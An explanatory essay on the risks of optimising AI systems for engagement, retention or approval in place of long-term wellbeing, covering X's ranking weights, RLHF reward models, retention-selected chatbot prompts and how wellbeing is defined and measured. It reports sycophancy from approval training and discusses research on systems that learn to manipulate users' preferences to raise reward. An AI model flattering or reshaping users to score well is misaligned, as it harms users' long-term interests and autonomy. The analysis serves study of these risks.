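# Wellbeing and engagement as objectives for AI systems: the risk of optimising measurable proxies

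## What do engagement and wellbeing objectives ask a system to do?

Developers can try to maximise engagement or wellbeing when they build software that talks to people or chooses what they see. Engagement means observable use of a product, such as clicks, time spent, messages sent and return visits. Wellbeing means how well a person's life goes for them, and theories differ on what that consists of. Most recommender systems, the software that picks posts, videos or articles for each user, optimise for engagement. According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop of researchers, journalists and platform staff, this holds even at public-interest news organisations such as the BBC. Chatbots have since made the choice of objective more personal, because people now ask them about relationships, habits and hard decisions. In the conference paper *Position*, Anderson,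 Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should offer at least one mode optimised for users' long-term wellbeing instead of their approval of the next reply.

An objective is what developers train a system, or select a version of it, to maximise. Engineers have to express it as a number, so they write an objective function. Jonathan Stray's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, published by Partnership on AI, describes this function as code that defines how good a possible output would be. The target is what the developer cares about, here the user's wellbeing, and a proxy is a measurable quantity used in its place. Whether a quantity is a proxy depends on the developer's purpose. Hours of use are the target for a company that cares only about use, but they are a proxy, and possibly a poor one, for a company that wants its users to be better off.

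Two common proxies are retention and approval. Retention is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. *Sports Agent* (2026), a paper on a chatbot for sports statistics, uses a strict version, in which a user is retained at seven days only if they return exactly seven days after their first active date. Someone who comes back on days six and eight but not day seven does not count. Approval is a user's immediate rating of a response, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers.

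A definition of wellbeing needs to include a time span. Anderson and colleagues use the word for how far an interaction supports a person's functioning and life over the longer run, and they list outcomes that may appear only days or weeks after a conversation, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal. Short-term pleasure is how good an experience feels while it lasts. An athlete can be proud of a hard training session that hurt, and someone can enjoy an evening of snacks and scrolling while knowing it does them no good. Long-term balance is more demanding than either wellbeing or pleasure, because it requires wellbeing to last over time and extend across the parts of a life, without sacrificing one part for another.

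An engagement objective requires a system to choose the output that makes a person most likely to do something on the product, while a wellbeing objective requires it to choose the output that makes the person's life go better, even if they never open the product again.

### How a recommender ranks posts

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its code to show where the objective sits. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the version from 2025. When a user opens the For You timeline, the software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts. For each one, a model predicts the probability that this particular user will take each of 15 actions, such as liking, replying or reposting. The base score of a post is a weighted sum of those predictions:

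score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. The system then applies further multipliers and filters, and places posts with higher scores higher in the feed. Arvind Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) described an earlier release of the same code as a standard engagement-prediction algorithm of the kind most major platforms use.

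The probabilities come from data about past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights. They decide how much a reply counts relative to a like, and that decision determines what the feed maximises. In the 2025 code, all 30 weights defaulted to zero and the real values were kept elsewhere, so Bekavac and Mayer could see which actions X predicted but not how it weighted them.

X published the weights in August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian trade-press report, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link to a post. The weights for negative reactions are much larger in magnitude, at −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. The weights multiply probabilities, not counts, so some readers of the code were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. A user is on average more than a thousand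 times less likely to report a post than to like it, so reports would hardly affect the score without a large weight. According to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, each second a user is predicted to spend on a post also adds 0.004 to the score.

Some invented probabilities show the effect. Suppose a friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like from this user, a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 0.001% chance of a report. Its score on those three terms is 0.05 + 0.025 − 0.002, or about 0.073. A provocative political post has a 4% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report, so it scores 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.023, or about 0.147. The political post scores twice as high, though the user is less than half as likely to like it. No term in the sum measures whether the user was glad to have seen either post. The negative terms come closest, but they cover only displeasure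 strong enough to make someone press a button.

### How developers train a chatbot and choose between versions

A chatbot has no list of posts to rank, and its objective enters in at least two places.

The first is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare candidate responses to the same message and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human judgements. Its score for each of the chatbot's responses serves as the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

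Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked alternative responses by how engaging they were. The reward model gives each response a score r, and it puts the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

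If the scores are equal, A wins half the time, and if A leads by one point, it wins about 73 times in 100. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until these probabilities match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. Meta also trained models on its users' behaviour. One predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and another predicted whether they would give a thumbs-up. The developers used both to pick sample responses for the chatbot to learn from. Training on approval risks making a model flatter users, a problem that became public in April 2025 when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that did this.

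The second place is the choice of which version to release. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns live users to the current version or a new one, counts what each group does, and keeps the version with the better count. Meta ran seven-day tests. Seven of the eight models it deployed after the public launch increased engagement over the baseline, and the largest gains were 8.8% in what the company calls breadth and 19.4% in depth.

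The metric a company uses to choose between versions of a system is also an objective, even if no training signal contains it. Suppose a developer trains ten versions purely for accuracy and politeness, gives each to a different group of users, and keeps the one that brings the most people back the next day. The versions will differ in small ways, such as how warmly they sign off or how often they end on a question, and some of those differences will affect return visits. The version the developer keeps has more of whatever brought people back. If the developer makes new variants of that version and repeats the test, the effect accumulates, even if nobody knows which features are responsible.

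Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, has published something close to this. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) changed only Ash's system prompt, the instructions a language model receives before each conversation. In each of eight cycles, they tested up to three new prompts against the current one for about 48 hours. They first excluded any new prompt that did worse on checks for safety or sycophancy (agreement or praise that the facts don't justify). They then kept the remaining prompt that raised next-day retention the most, or the current prompt if none raised it.

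Compounding the measured gains gives a 29.4% rise in retention. That figure is too high, because a prompt that wins a noisy test usually owes part of its result to luck. After correcting for this, Zhu and colleagues put the gain at 13.2%. Only two of the eight cycles passed the paper's 95% threshold individually, so even weak and noisy selection raised retention when the company repeated it. Retention also influenced the drafting of new prompts, because the software agents that wrote them analysed how events in earlier conversations related to retention. A later paper on Ash, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), explicitly models return visits, using a finished dialogue to estimate the probability that the user will come back.

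### The same question for the tenth time

In an invented case, a user asks a chatbot at one in the morning whether their partner still loves them, for the tenth time this month. A soothing answer would say that everything they have described sounds like love and that they have no reason to worry. A candid answer would admit that a chatbot cannot know what the partner feels, point out that this is the tenth time they have asked and that reassurance has not lasted, and suggest talking to the partner during the day.

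Either answer could lead to more time spent that night. A soothed user may put the phone down after two minutes, while an annoyed one may argue for twenty. Over the month, the soothing answer probably leads to more time spent, if the relief wears off and the user comes back for more. Next-day retention would then count each night the user returns with the question as a success. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), which presents a method for predicting engagement with a conversational assistant, measures whether a user returns within six hours. It acknowledges that this measure doesn't distinguish users who came back because the assistant was useful from those who came back because it was not.

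Thumbs-up ratings favour the soothing answer more clearly, because it is kinder to read and the person rating it is tired and frightened. If 73 in 100 raters prefer it, the reward model scores it about one point above the candid answer, and training then makes soothing answers more common for all users.

The score that matters is the user's state three months later, which is not available on the night of the conversation. The candid answer may prove better if the user talks to the partner and no longer needs to ask. But a frank reply at that hour might leave a distressed person awake until four, and comfort may be right the first time someone asks. To find out, somebody would have to reach the user three months later, ask good questions, and work out how much of any change came from one reply among hundreds.

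### The case for engagement, and what it assumes

Developers had practical reasons for choosing engagement. Early recommenders asked people directly what they thought. In the mid-1990s GroupLens invited readers of Usenet, then the main discussion forum on the internet, to rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix later collected star ratings. Partnership on AI recounts that it was hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to clicks and purchases. Behaviour can be recorded immediately, with almost no effort, and for every user, including those who would never fill in a survey. By contrast, platform staff at the workshop reported that only one or two percent of their users adjust any explicit control.

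An engagement objective also leaves users to judge what is good for them. A developer who overrides adults' choices for their own good needs some authority to do so, and it is not obvious where a software company would get it. People abandon useless products, and a system that nobody uses cannot do any good, whether advertising, subscriptions or charity pays for it.

Retention is better evidence than clicks that users find an app worthwhile. A headline can trick someone into a click, but a person who still opens the app months later has had time to judge whether it is worth using. Tom Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by engagement*, reports that in experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently show substantially higher long-run retention than users with chronological feeds. He says platforms value engagement as a means to retention.

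Zhu and colleagues extend the argument to Ash, a health product. Software logs retention automatically, whereas clinical questionnaires burden users and miss those who drop out. People who use Ash more also improve more on the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire for symptoms of depression. And nobody can measure a long-term benefit unless enough users return. These points are reasonable, but they come from a company with an interest in the answer. The link with the PHQ-9 is also weaker support than it looks, because people who are already recovering may be more likely to keep using Ash.

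Any number that a server can log costs little to collect and covers every user, but using it as a guide to wellbeing assumes that behaviour reveals what is good for the person. Economists call the narrower step, from what people choose to what they want, revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, think platforms are wrong to rely on even that step. In their example, a host sees a guest finish a bowl of chips, infers that the guest wants more, and refills it. The guest finishes the second bowl too and goes home wishing they had eaten less. Because the host was attentive and meant well, Kleinberg and colleagues place the fault in the inference, and see the problem as going beyond any particular company's incentives. They then build a formal model of it.

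Data from X suggest that the inference fails in practice too. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a survey of 715 users that compared their basic values with what appeared in their feeds. The ranking was more likely to amplify posts at odds with a user's values than posts in line with them, partly because people respond to what angers them. The study shows that a reply is poor evidence that someone wants more of the same, but it does not measure harm, since a post can clash with someone's values and still do them good.

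Even where a behaviour tracks wellbeing today, optimising for that behaviour can end the correlation. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original point in 1975 about British monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. This could happen with Ash. Heavier use may well go with recovery among people who came back of their own accord, but repeatedly selecting for return visits can add users who come back for other reasons, and the association may not hold for them.

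This raises the questions of why the better objective is so hard to write down and measure, and what goes wrong when developers optimise a proxy for it.

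## Why is long-term balance harder to specify than short-term pleasure?

Pleasure suits an objective function because a developer can treat it as one quantity that a person has more or less of at each moment. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, defined happiness over a period as the average of how good or bad its moments feel. On his account, the brain keeps up a running evaluation of the current state on a scale from good to bad, with a natural zero at "neither pleasant nor unpleasant". If u₁ is the score of the first moment and n is the number of moments, then

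objective happiness = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, put the length of a moment at up to three seconds, which gives about 20,000 in a waking day. Nobody can report on all of them, but researchers can ask people at random times to rate how they feel and use those ratings to estimate the average. Only the rule for combining the ratings is objective, since the ratings themselves are subjective.

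The rule assumes that people can tell good moments from bad ones, rank how intense they are, and use the scale much as others do. It also assumes that all moments count equally and that the order in which pleasures come makes no difference. The assumption about order can hold even though a rich lunch before a tennis match spoils the tennis, because that effect is already reflected in the lower score for the tennis.

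*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) works out the mathematics of this approach, but the theory applies only where somebody has already judged separately that pleasure is a relevant standard for the outcome. A developer who aims at long-term balance has to make that judgement and several more.

### Which theory of wellbeing

Philosophers use "wellbeing" for what is good for a person in itself, unlike money, which is good only for what it brings. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) follows Derek Parfit in sorting theories of wellbeing into three families. Hedonists define wellbeing as the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists define it as getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Many psychologists favour eudaimonism,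 an idea from Aristotle that wellbeing means flourishing through virtuous activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* treats eudaimonism as a version of the objective list theory.

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to take a highly paid job many miles from their friends and family. The encyclopedia mentions this as a choice on which these theories can imply different answers.

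A hedonist assistant would estimate how the user's days would feel in each place, including the commute and the evenings alone, and recommend the place where they would feel better overall. An assistant built on a desire theory would prioritise what the user most wants, so if they have wanted for years to run a laboratory and this job leads there, it would help them go, even if they would be less cheerful. An assistant with an objective list would count the lost friendships as a harm even if the user soon stopped missing their friends. A eudaimonist assistant would consider how the work would affect the user's abilities and character, and might favour the harder job for that reason.

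Each theory has awkward consequences. The encyclopedia describes a soul who may choose between eighty years as a human and the life of an oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but can live as long as one likes. If pleasure adds up, a long enough oyster life must be better than the human one, yet many people would refuse it however long it was. The encyclopedia doesn't treat this as decisive, because some people would choose the oyster's life. For a recommender, the equivalent would be ranking a mildly pleasant feed above an evening with friends if the feed went on long enough.

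A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that life-satisfaction theories amount to a kind of desire theory, concerned with what people want for their lives as a whole. A company that adopted a life-satisfaction survey as its target would unknowingly have chosen a theory of wellbeing, because the survey seems neutral when people judge their own lives by their own standards.

Anderson and colleagues, who want chatbots to offer a wellbeing mode, decline to commit to any philosophical doctrine. They take from these traditions only the point that immediate satisfaction is an incomplete guide. That is enough to criticise the present objective but not to write a new one, because the assistant has to answer the question about the job, and the theories can imply different answers.

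### How to combine the parts of a life

If the developer settles on a list of goods, the next problem is to combine the scores for each good into one. A user's relationships, sleep and work might score 10, 10 and 1 in week A, and 6, 6 and 6 in week B.

| Rule | Week A (10, 10, 1) | Week B (6, 6, 6) | Better week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 6 | A |
| Minimum | 1 | 6 | B |
| Geometric mean | about 4.6 | 6 | B |

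Under the mean, a point gained in one part of life, such as sleep, makes up for a point lost in another, such as work. An assistant that maximised the mean could let the user's work collapse as long as the other two scores rose by enough. Under the minimum, only the worst part counts. That protects the neglected part, but it also makes week A no better than a week of 1, 1 and 1, which is hard to believe.

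The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so raising work from 1 to 2 helps as much as doubling either of the other scores. This comes closer to what people mean by balance, but the result depends on where the scale starts. If the same user had answered on a scale from 10 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, the scores would be 20, 20 and 11 for week A and 16, 16 and 16 for week B. The geometric means would then be about 16.4 and 16, so week A would win and the advice would be reversed just because the form was numbered differently. The arithmetic mean doesn't have this problem, which is one reason people use it.

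The result also depends on how finely the developer divides up the user's life. If "relationships" becomes "family" and "friends", each scored 10 in week A, the mean for that week rises from 7 to 7.75 although nothing in the user's life has changed. Published lists of the parts of wellbeing also differ. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) divides wellbeing into cognitive capacity, social health, emotional wellbeing, and identity and agency, with no separate category for sleep or bodily health. The psychologist Martin Seligman lists positive emotion, engagement (absorption in an activity), relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

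The developer also has to choose the period over which a life should balance. A doctor on a demanding rota, for example, might alternate between weeks that score 10, 10 and 1 on three parts of life and weeks that score 1, 1 and 10. If the developer takes the minimum of each week and then averages the weeks, the result is 1. If the developer averages each part of life over the fortnight and then takes the minimum, the result is 5.5. The order of these two operations therefore determines whether the doctor's life counts as badly unbalanced or fairly steady.

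### When more is worse

All three rules assume that a higher score in any part is never worse. This is false for many parts of life, such as sleep, work and exercise, which people can do too much of. The World Happiness Report's *Insights from the First Global Survey of Balance and Harmony*, a chapter by the psychologist Tim Lomas and colleagues, defines balance as the elements of something being in proportion or equilibrium. In the chapter's account, this usually means skill in finding the right amount, rather than a crude average or a simple midpoint. The chapter connects this skill with the Goldilocks principle and Aristotle's golden mean. Harmony is slightly different, and means that the elements fit together and complement one another. For example, a work team can have a balanced mix of skills and still not get on.

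An engineer can express the right amount as a set point, a value from which departures in either direction cost something:

penalty = w₁(x₁ − s₁)² + w₂(x₂ − s₂)² + …

Here x₁ is the amount of one thing, s₁ is its set point and w₁ is its importance. If the set point for sleep is eight hours, nights of five and eleven hours both incur a penalty of 9w₁, while a night of seven hours incurs a penalty of only w₁. This kind of objective gives a system a reason to stop. If time spent with the assistant is one of the amounts, pushing use above the set point lowers the system's score, whereas an engagement objective keeps rewarding more messages.

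For some appetites, the body supplies the set point. Salt tastes better to someone short of sodium, and as Kahneman and colleagues note, the pleasure of food normally falls to zero or below when a person keeps eating past satiation. People get no equally dependable signal that they have had enough reassurance or worked enough overtime, so the developer must find the set point some other way. Using a population average would penalise a new parent for sleeping badly and a marathon runner for running so much. Using the user's own habits would make whatever they do now the standard, even if that is four hours of scrolling. Asking the user is better, though people may never have thought about how many evenings alone are right for them. Treating too little and too much as equally bad, as the formula does, is also a guess, since three hours too little sleep may do more harm than three hours too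 much.

Lomas and colleagues helped add a yes-or-no question to the 2020 Gallup World Poll on whether people feel the various aspects of their life are in balance. In Finland and Malta 90.4% said yes, compared with 20.2% in Zimbabwe. *One in Three Worldwide Lack Balance in Life* (Mehanna and Lomas, 2022) reports that about a third of the world's people feel out of balance. Researchers had associated balance with Eastern cultures, but the ten highest-scoring countries were all European. The question works for a survey because each person decides which parts of life count, how much each matters and what level of each is right. But a system trying to help can't tell from a "no" which part of the person's life is too large or too small.

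### How to combine the times of a life

Suppose that, by taking the job in the distant city, the user would lose 2 points of wellbeing a month for the first year, from loneliness, and then gain 1 point a month for four years. Simple addition gives −24 + 48, a net gain of 24. But engineers who train systems over many steps often discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor that shrinks with delay. If the factor is 0.95 a month, the loss comes to about 18.4 and the gain to about 9.9, so the move now gives a net loss of about 8.5. Kahneman and his co-authors gave all moments equal weight, but a developer may have reasons to discount, since forecasts about the fourth year are poor and the user may have left by then. In this example, the advice depends on a discount factor that the user would probably never see.

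Even without discounting, adding up wellbeing over time ignores whether a life improves or declines. Some philosophers think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain the same total. Adding also assumes that later gains can make up for any loss. Chang (2026) argues in *Architectural Wisdom*, a position paper that reports no trials, that an objective should state in advance which losses nothing can make up for.

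Adaptation makes the forecast harder. People get used to much of what happens to them, so a pay rise or a new flat may lift their mood for only a few months. Anderson and colleagues conclude that a chatbot that optimises for momentary boosts may produce no lasting improvement. People also adapt to losses. If a user gets used to seeing nobody at weekends, their mood recovers and the isolation no longer counts as a problem under a hedonist objective, although it is as bad as before under an objective-list theory.

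Specifying long-term balance also requires deciding whether to ask people how they feel or how they felt. Kahneman and Riis distinguish an experiencing self, which lives each moment, from a remembering self, which evaluates the past and makes decisions. Their assessments of the same life can differ. In a study of 1,018 working women in Texas, income had a correlation of 0.20 with general life satisfaction but only 0.05 with enjoyment over the course of a day. Divorced women reported slightly lower life satisfaction than married women but slightly better moods. These are only small correlations, but they suggest that the user might look back on a year in the well-paid job with approval without having enjoyed the days much more.

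People's memory of an episode also differs from the sum of its moments. Under the peak-end rule, people judge a past episode largely by its most intense moment and its ending, and its length hardly matters. In a study described by Kahneman and colleagues, patients rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy. The average of the peak and the end correlated at 0.67 with their later rating of the whole procedure. Duration correlated at only 0.03, though it varied widely around a mean of 23 minutes. In a later trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable but, for many patients, less painful than what came before. The patients who had it remembered the procedure as less bad than the other half did.

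People act on these memories. In another experiment, participants held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by one degree and hurt a little less. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, participants tended to pick the longer one, even though it involved more pain in total.

The peak-end effect is well established. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end score and later judgements, with essentially no effect of duration. But the plain average of an experience predicted those judgements about as well, so people don't forget the ordinary moments altogether. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) found peak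 and end effects in the daily lives of 1,889 people, and their strength varied with the wording of the question.

A developer's choice between the experiencing self and the remembering self changes what the system learns to do. The system must improve most of the minutes to raise moment-by-moment pleasure, but it could raise remembered pleasure with one striking moment and a warm goodbye, even if the rest of the evening was wasted. The remembering self may still be right to give some moments, such as a graduation or a reconciliation, more weight than their few minutes. *Extracting meaning from past affective experiences* (2000), a review of the peak-end research, points to the personal meaning that particular moments carry. Kahneman once treated people's evaluations of their lives as flawed readings of their experience, but he gave up that view in his chapter with Riis. The chapter leaves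 open which kind of wellbeing should count when they diverge.

### When the system changes what the user wants

People's preferences change, and a system that talks to someone every day can help change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then be content with an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the first request.

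To study this, Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of sequential decisions, in which an agent collects a reward at each step. In their version, the reward depends on the person's state of mind, which the agent's actions can alter. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He doesn't want them, so the first exposure scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates every further exposure at +100. The running total goes from −100 to 0 to +100, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead does best by converting him. The system has correctly maximised the sum of Bob's own evaluations at each moment, which is close in form to objective happiness.

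Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him, but the same rule would fail people who start with different preferences. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would act to keep him one. In a case Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it, which they score as −10 for every step. A system that judged by his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

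Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose evaluations they use, and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user at each moment | Rewards turning users into people who are easier to please |
| Final | The user at the end, looking back | Ignores earlier objections, so successful manipulation pays |
| Initial | The user at the start | Can lock in old views or lead to a life the user comes to dislike |
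| Natural shifts | The user as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people develop further, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | The user at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often makes inaction the only choice |
| Myopic | The user now, ignoring all later steps | Can still reward manipulation, and limits what the system can do |
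| Privileged | One version of the user, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every version the user could become, none of which may be worse off than without the system | One dissenting version can rule out everything but inaction |

They compare standard RLHF to the "final" objective, because a rater judges a response after reading it. By then the response may already have flattered the rater or left out something inconvenient.

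Optimising over a longer period can make a system less short-sighted than one trained on engagement or approval, but it can also encourage manipulation. A system that plans only one step ahead cannot carry out slow manipulation, but it may choose clickbait, since the user's loss of trust comes later. Planning further ahead lets the system take that loss into account, which was one motive for YouTube to explore longer horizons. It also gives slow manipulation time to work. For a simplified case with two possible states of mind, Carroll and colleagues prove that if the changed user would yield a higher average reward in the long run, a system that adds up real-time rewards will have an incentive to change the user once its horizon is long enough. So if a company replaced the thumbs-up with a satisfaction rating three months later, the system might spend those months lowering the user's standards.

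People sometimes welcome influence on their preferences. They learn to like chili peppers or opera, and many are glad that someone pushed them to try. The numbers in Bob's case would fit a reluctant opera-goer equally well. Carroll and colleagues accept that the same mathematics can describe good and bad influence, and that its structure alone may not identify the right objective. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

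### Whose wellbeing counts

The user with the job offer may have a partner who would have to move too, and an ageing father who would stay behind. An assistant could consider only the user, add the others' wellbeing to the total with some weight, or serve the user within limits on harm to anyone else. Anderson and colleagues favour such limits. Adding the scores would bring back the problem of the two weeks, because 10, 10 and 1 could as easily be the scores of three people in one family.

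Attending to the user's wellbeing partly protects other people, since the user's life goes worse if their father is miserable. But it protects them only as far as the user cares about them, so it does nothing for a stranger. Ratings also leave other people out. If someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel, only that person can rate the answer. Denton and colleagues cite research suggesting that flattering systems can make people feel less responsible for their part in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. They also list effects that no single conversation would reveal, such as creative work becoming more alike or norms of give and take weakening as people get used to undemanding company. Researchers have warned of several of these larger effects but not yet measured them, and nobody has the estimates needed to include them in an objective.

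### The charge of paternalism

Each of these choices builds a value judgement into the product. Critics object that a company optimising for wellbeing imposes its judgements on adults who asked for help with something else. The objection is strongest against objective lists, since the assistant would then pursue goods that the user may not want. Heavy-handed guidance can also fail in practice, because it can make people resist and stop using the product.

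Anderson and colleagues accept that the worry is real. Their wellbeing mode would be opt-in, and the present default would remain. Users would pick a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the evidence or the user's own stated goals. The user could always overrule it or leave the mode. One can add that the existing arrangement isn't neutral either, because a system trained on approval already puts what the user wants now ahead of the same user's later interests, and no user chose that priority.

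Developers impose their own values much less when the system relies on the user's stated goals. If someone has asked for help to drink less, an assistant that mentions their drinking is acting on a goal they chose. But a developer who takes this approach adopts a desire theory of wellbeing, along with its difficulties. Someone has to interpret vague goals such as "be healthier", and people's goals conflict. If the system has influenced the goals, as with Bob, the user's agreement is weaker evidence that the system has served them well.

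If users can always override their earlier instructions, the assistant cannot do what Alice asked, which was to refuse her later requests. Chang cites Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew that the Sirens' song would change his mind, and argues that refusing a later request can protect a person's agency if something has predictably captured their judgement. That may be right for Odysseus, who predicted this and chose the restraint himself. The principle is riskier for a company to apply, because it would have to decide whether a customer who wants to cancel a commitment has been captured or has simply reconsidered. A waiting period that the user sets in advance would be a compromise, though it would still bind them to their earlier decision for a while.

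Opt-in design leaves the largest gap. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and the framing of choices can still steer people, and they want these audited. An audit could measure how strongly a default steers people, but it wouldn't settle what the default should steer them toward. If chatbot users change their settings as rarely as users of recommender platforms do, an opt-in wellbeing mode will preserve users' freedom but reach very few of them. It may miss people who are too absorbed or distressed to look for a setting. Making the mode the default would reach them but bring back the original objection. A company has to choose some default settings, and for most users those settings will determine the system's objective.

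## Why is long-term wellbeing harder to measure than engagement?

A server logs every user's clicks within a second and in the same units. A change in life satisfaction leaves no record unless somebody asks about it. Most people ignore the request, and the answer that matters comes months later. *Understanding Long-Term Trajectories in Web-Based Happiness Interventions* reanalysed two randomised trials of online happiness programmes, in which participants filled in surveys 1, 3, 6 and 12 months after the programmes ended.

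Product teams work on much shorter timescales. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from online platforms and universities agreed on at a workshop about experiments. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. A typical one lasts between three days and three months, which is too short to measure even the companies' own commercial goals, such as the number of daily users in six months.

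### What the questionnaires ask

Researchers describe a questionnaire's reliability with two figures. Cronbach's alpha, normally between 0 and 1, is higher when a person's answers to different items agree. Test–retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. High figures show that a questionnaire measures something consistently, but not that it measures wellbeing.

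On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and his colleagues published in 1985, people judge their lives as a whole by rating five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal", from 1 to 7, for a total between 5 and 35. *Validation of Subjective Well-Being Measures Using Item Response Theory* lists values for internal consistency (alpha) between 0.79 and 0.89, and *Moderation of marital status and living arrangements*, a study of older Indian adults, cites a test–retest correlation of 0.85 over two weeks. In a survey with four waves, *Modeling Bivariate Change in Individual Differences* found that answers to single items correlated at only 0.55 to 0.58 across the waves. Single items are noisier than totals, and people's lives will have changed between waves. A retest correlation cannot separate error from real change, which is a problem when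 the aim is to detect change.

The PERMA Profiler measures each of the five elements in Seligman's model of wellbeing with three questions, and has eight more on matters such as health and loneliness. People answer questions such as "In general, how often do you feel joyful?" on a scale from 0 to 10. *The Importance of Well-Being on Resiliency of Filipino Adults* cites alphas, which measure internal consistency, from 0.71 to 0.94 across eight studies with 31,966 participants. *The validation of Chinese version of workplace PERMA-profiler* reports test-retest reliability of 0.70 to 0.92 for a Chinese version about working life.

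The World Health Organization's WHO-5 asks people to rate, from 0 to 5, how much of the time each of five statements was true over the past two weeks. One statement is "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits". Researchers add up the ratings and multiply by 4 to get a score out of 100, as *Treatment of schizophrenia evaluated via the pharmacopsychometric triangle* explains. *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients*, a trial with people leaving psychiatric hospital, reports an alpha of 0.90. It also reports that the WHO-5 correctly identifies 93% of people with depression and 83% of those without it. Those rates suit comparisons between groups better than decisions about individuals. If 100 of 1,000 users are depressed, the WHO-5 will flag 93 of them along with 153 of the other 900, so most of the people it flags will not be depressed.

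In experience sampling, people answer questions about the present moment, usually by phone and several times a day. This method comes closest to the average of moments that Kahneman proposed. *Momentary PERMA* reworded the PERMA items for experience sampling, so that the question about joy became "I am feeling joyful", answered on a slider from 0 to 100. Alphas for the five elements ranged from 0.85 to 0.92. The method relies less on memory than the others, but it interrupts people far more often, and fewer are likely to put up with it for months.

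Wellbeing questionnaires can give conflicting results for the same person. The WHO-5 has an item on waking up rested but none on relationships, while the PERMA Profiler has three on relationships. If a chatbot helped a lonely user to sleep but took up the evenings they used to spend with friends, their WHO-5 score might rise while their PERMA relationship score fell. Their score on the Satisfaction with Life Scale would depend on which change they decided mattered more.

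### What the answers mean

Someone who has just missed a train may rate their life lower than they would have an hour earlier. Question order can also affect the rating. If a survey asks about a person's marriage just before it asks about life in general, the marriage is on their mind and may count for more in the general answer.

Random assignment removes much of this problem. If a company assigns users at random to two versions of a chatbot, similar numbers in each group will have missed a train, and both groups will read the questions in the same order. These influences then add noise without favouring either version. But a survey inside the product can still favour one version. If the question appears straight after a soothing reply, the answer partly reflects momentary relief, so the more soothing version scores better. An email a few days later would avoid this, though fewer people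 would answer.

People also use the same scale differently, so one user's 6 may be another's 8. Random assignment evens this out as well, because each group gets a similar mix of generous and harsh raters. But when a company compares its users in two countries, they haven't been randomly assigned, so a difference in scores may partly reflect how people in each country use the scale.

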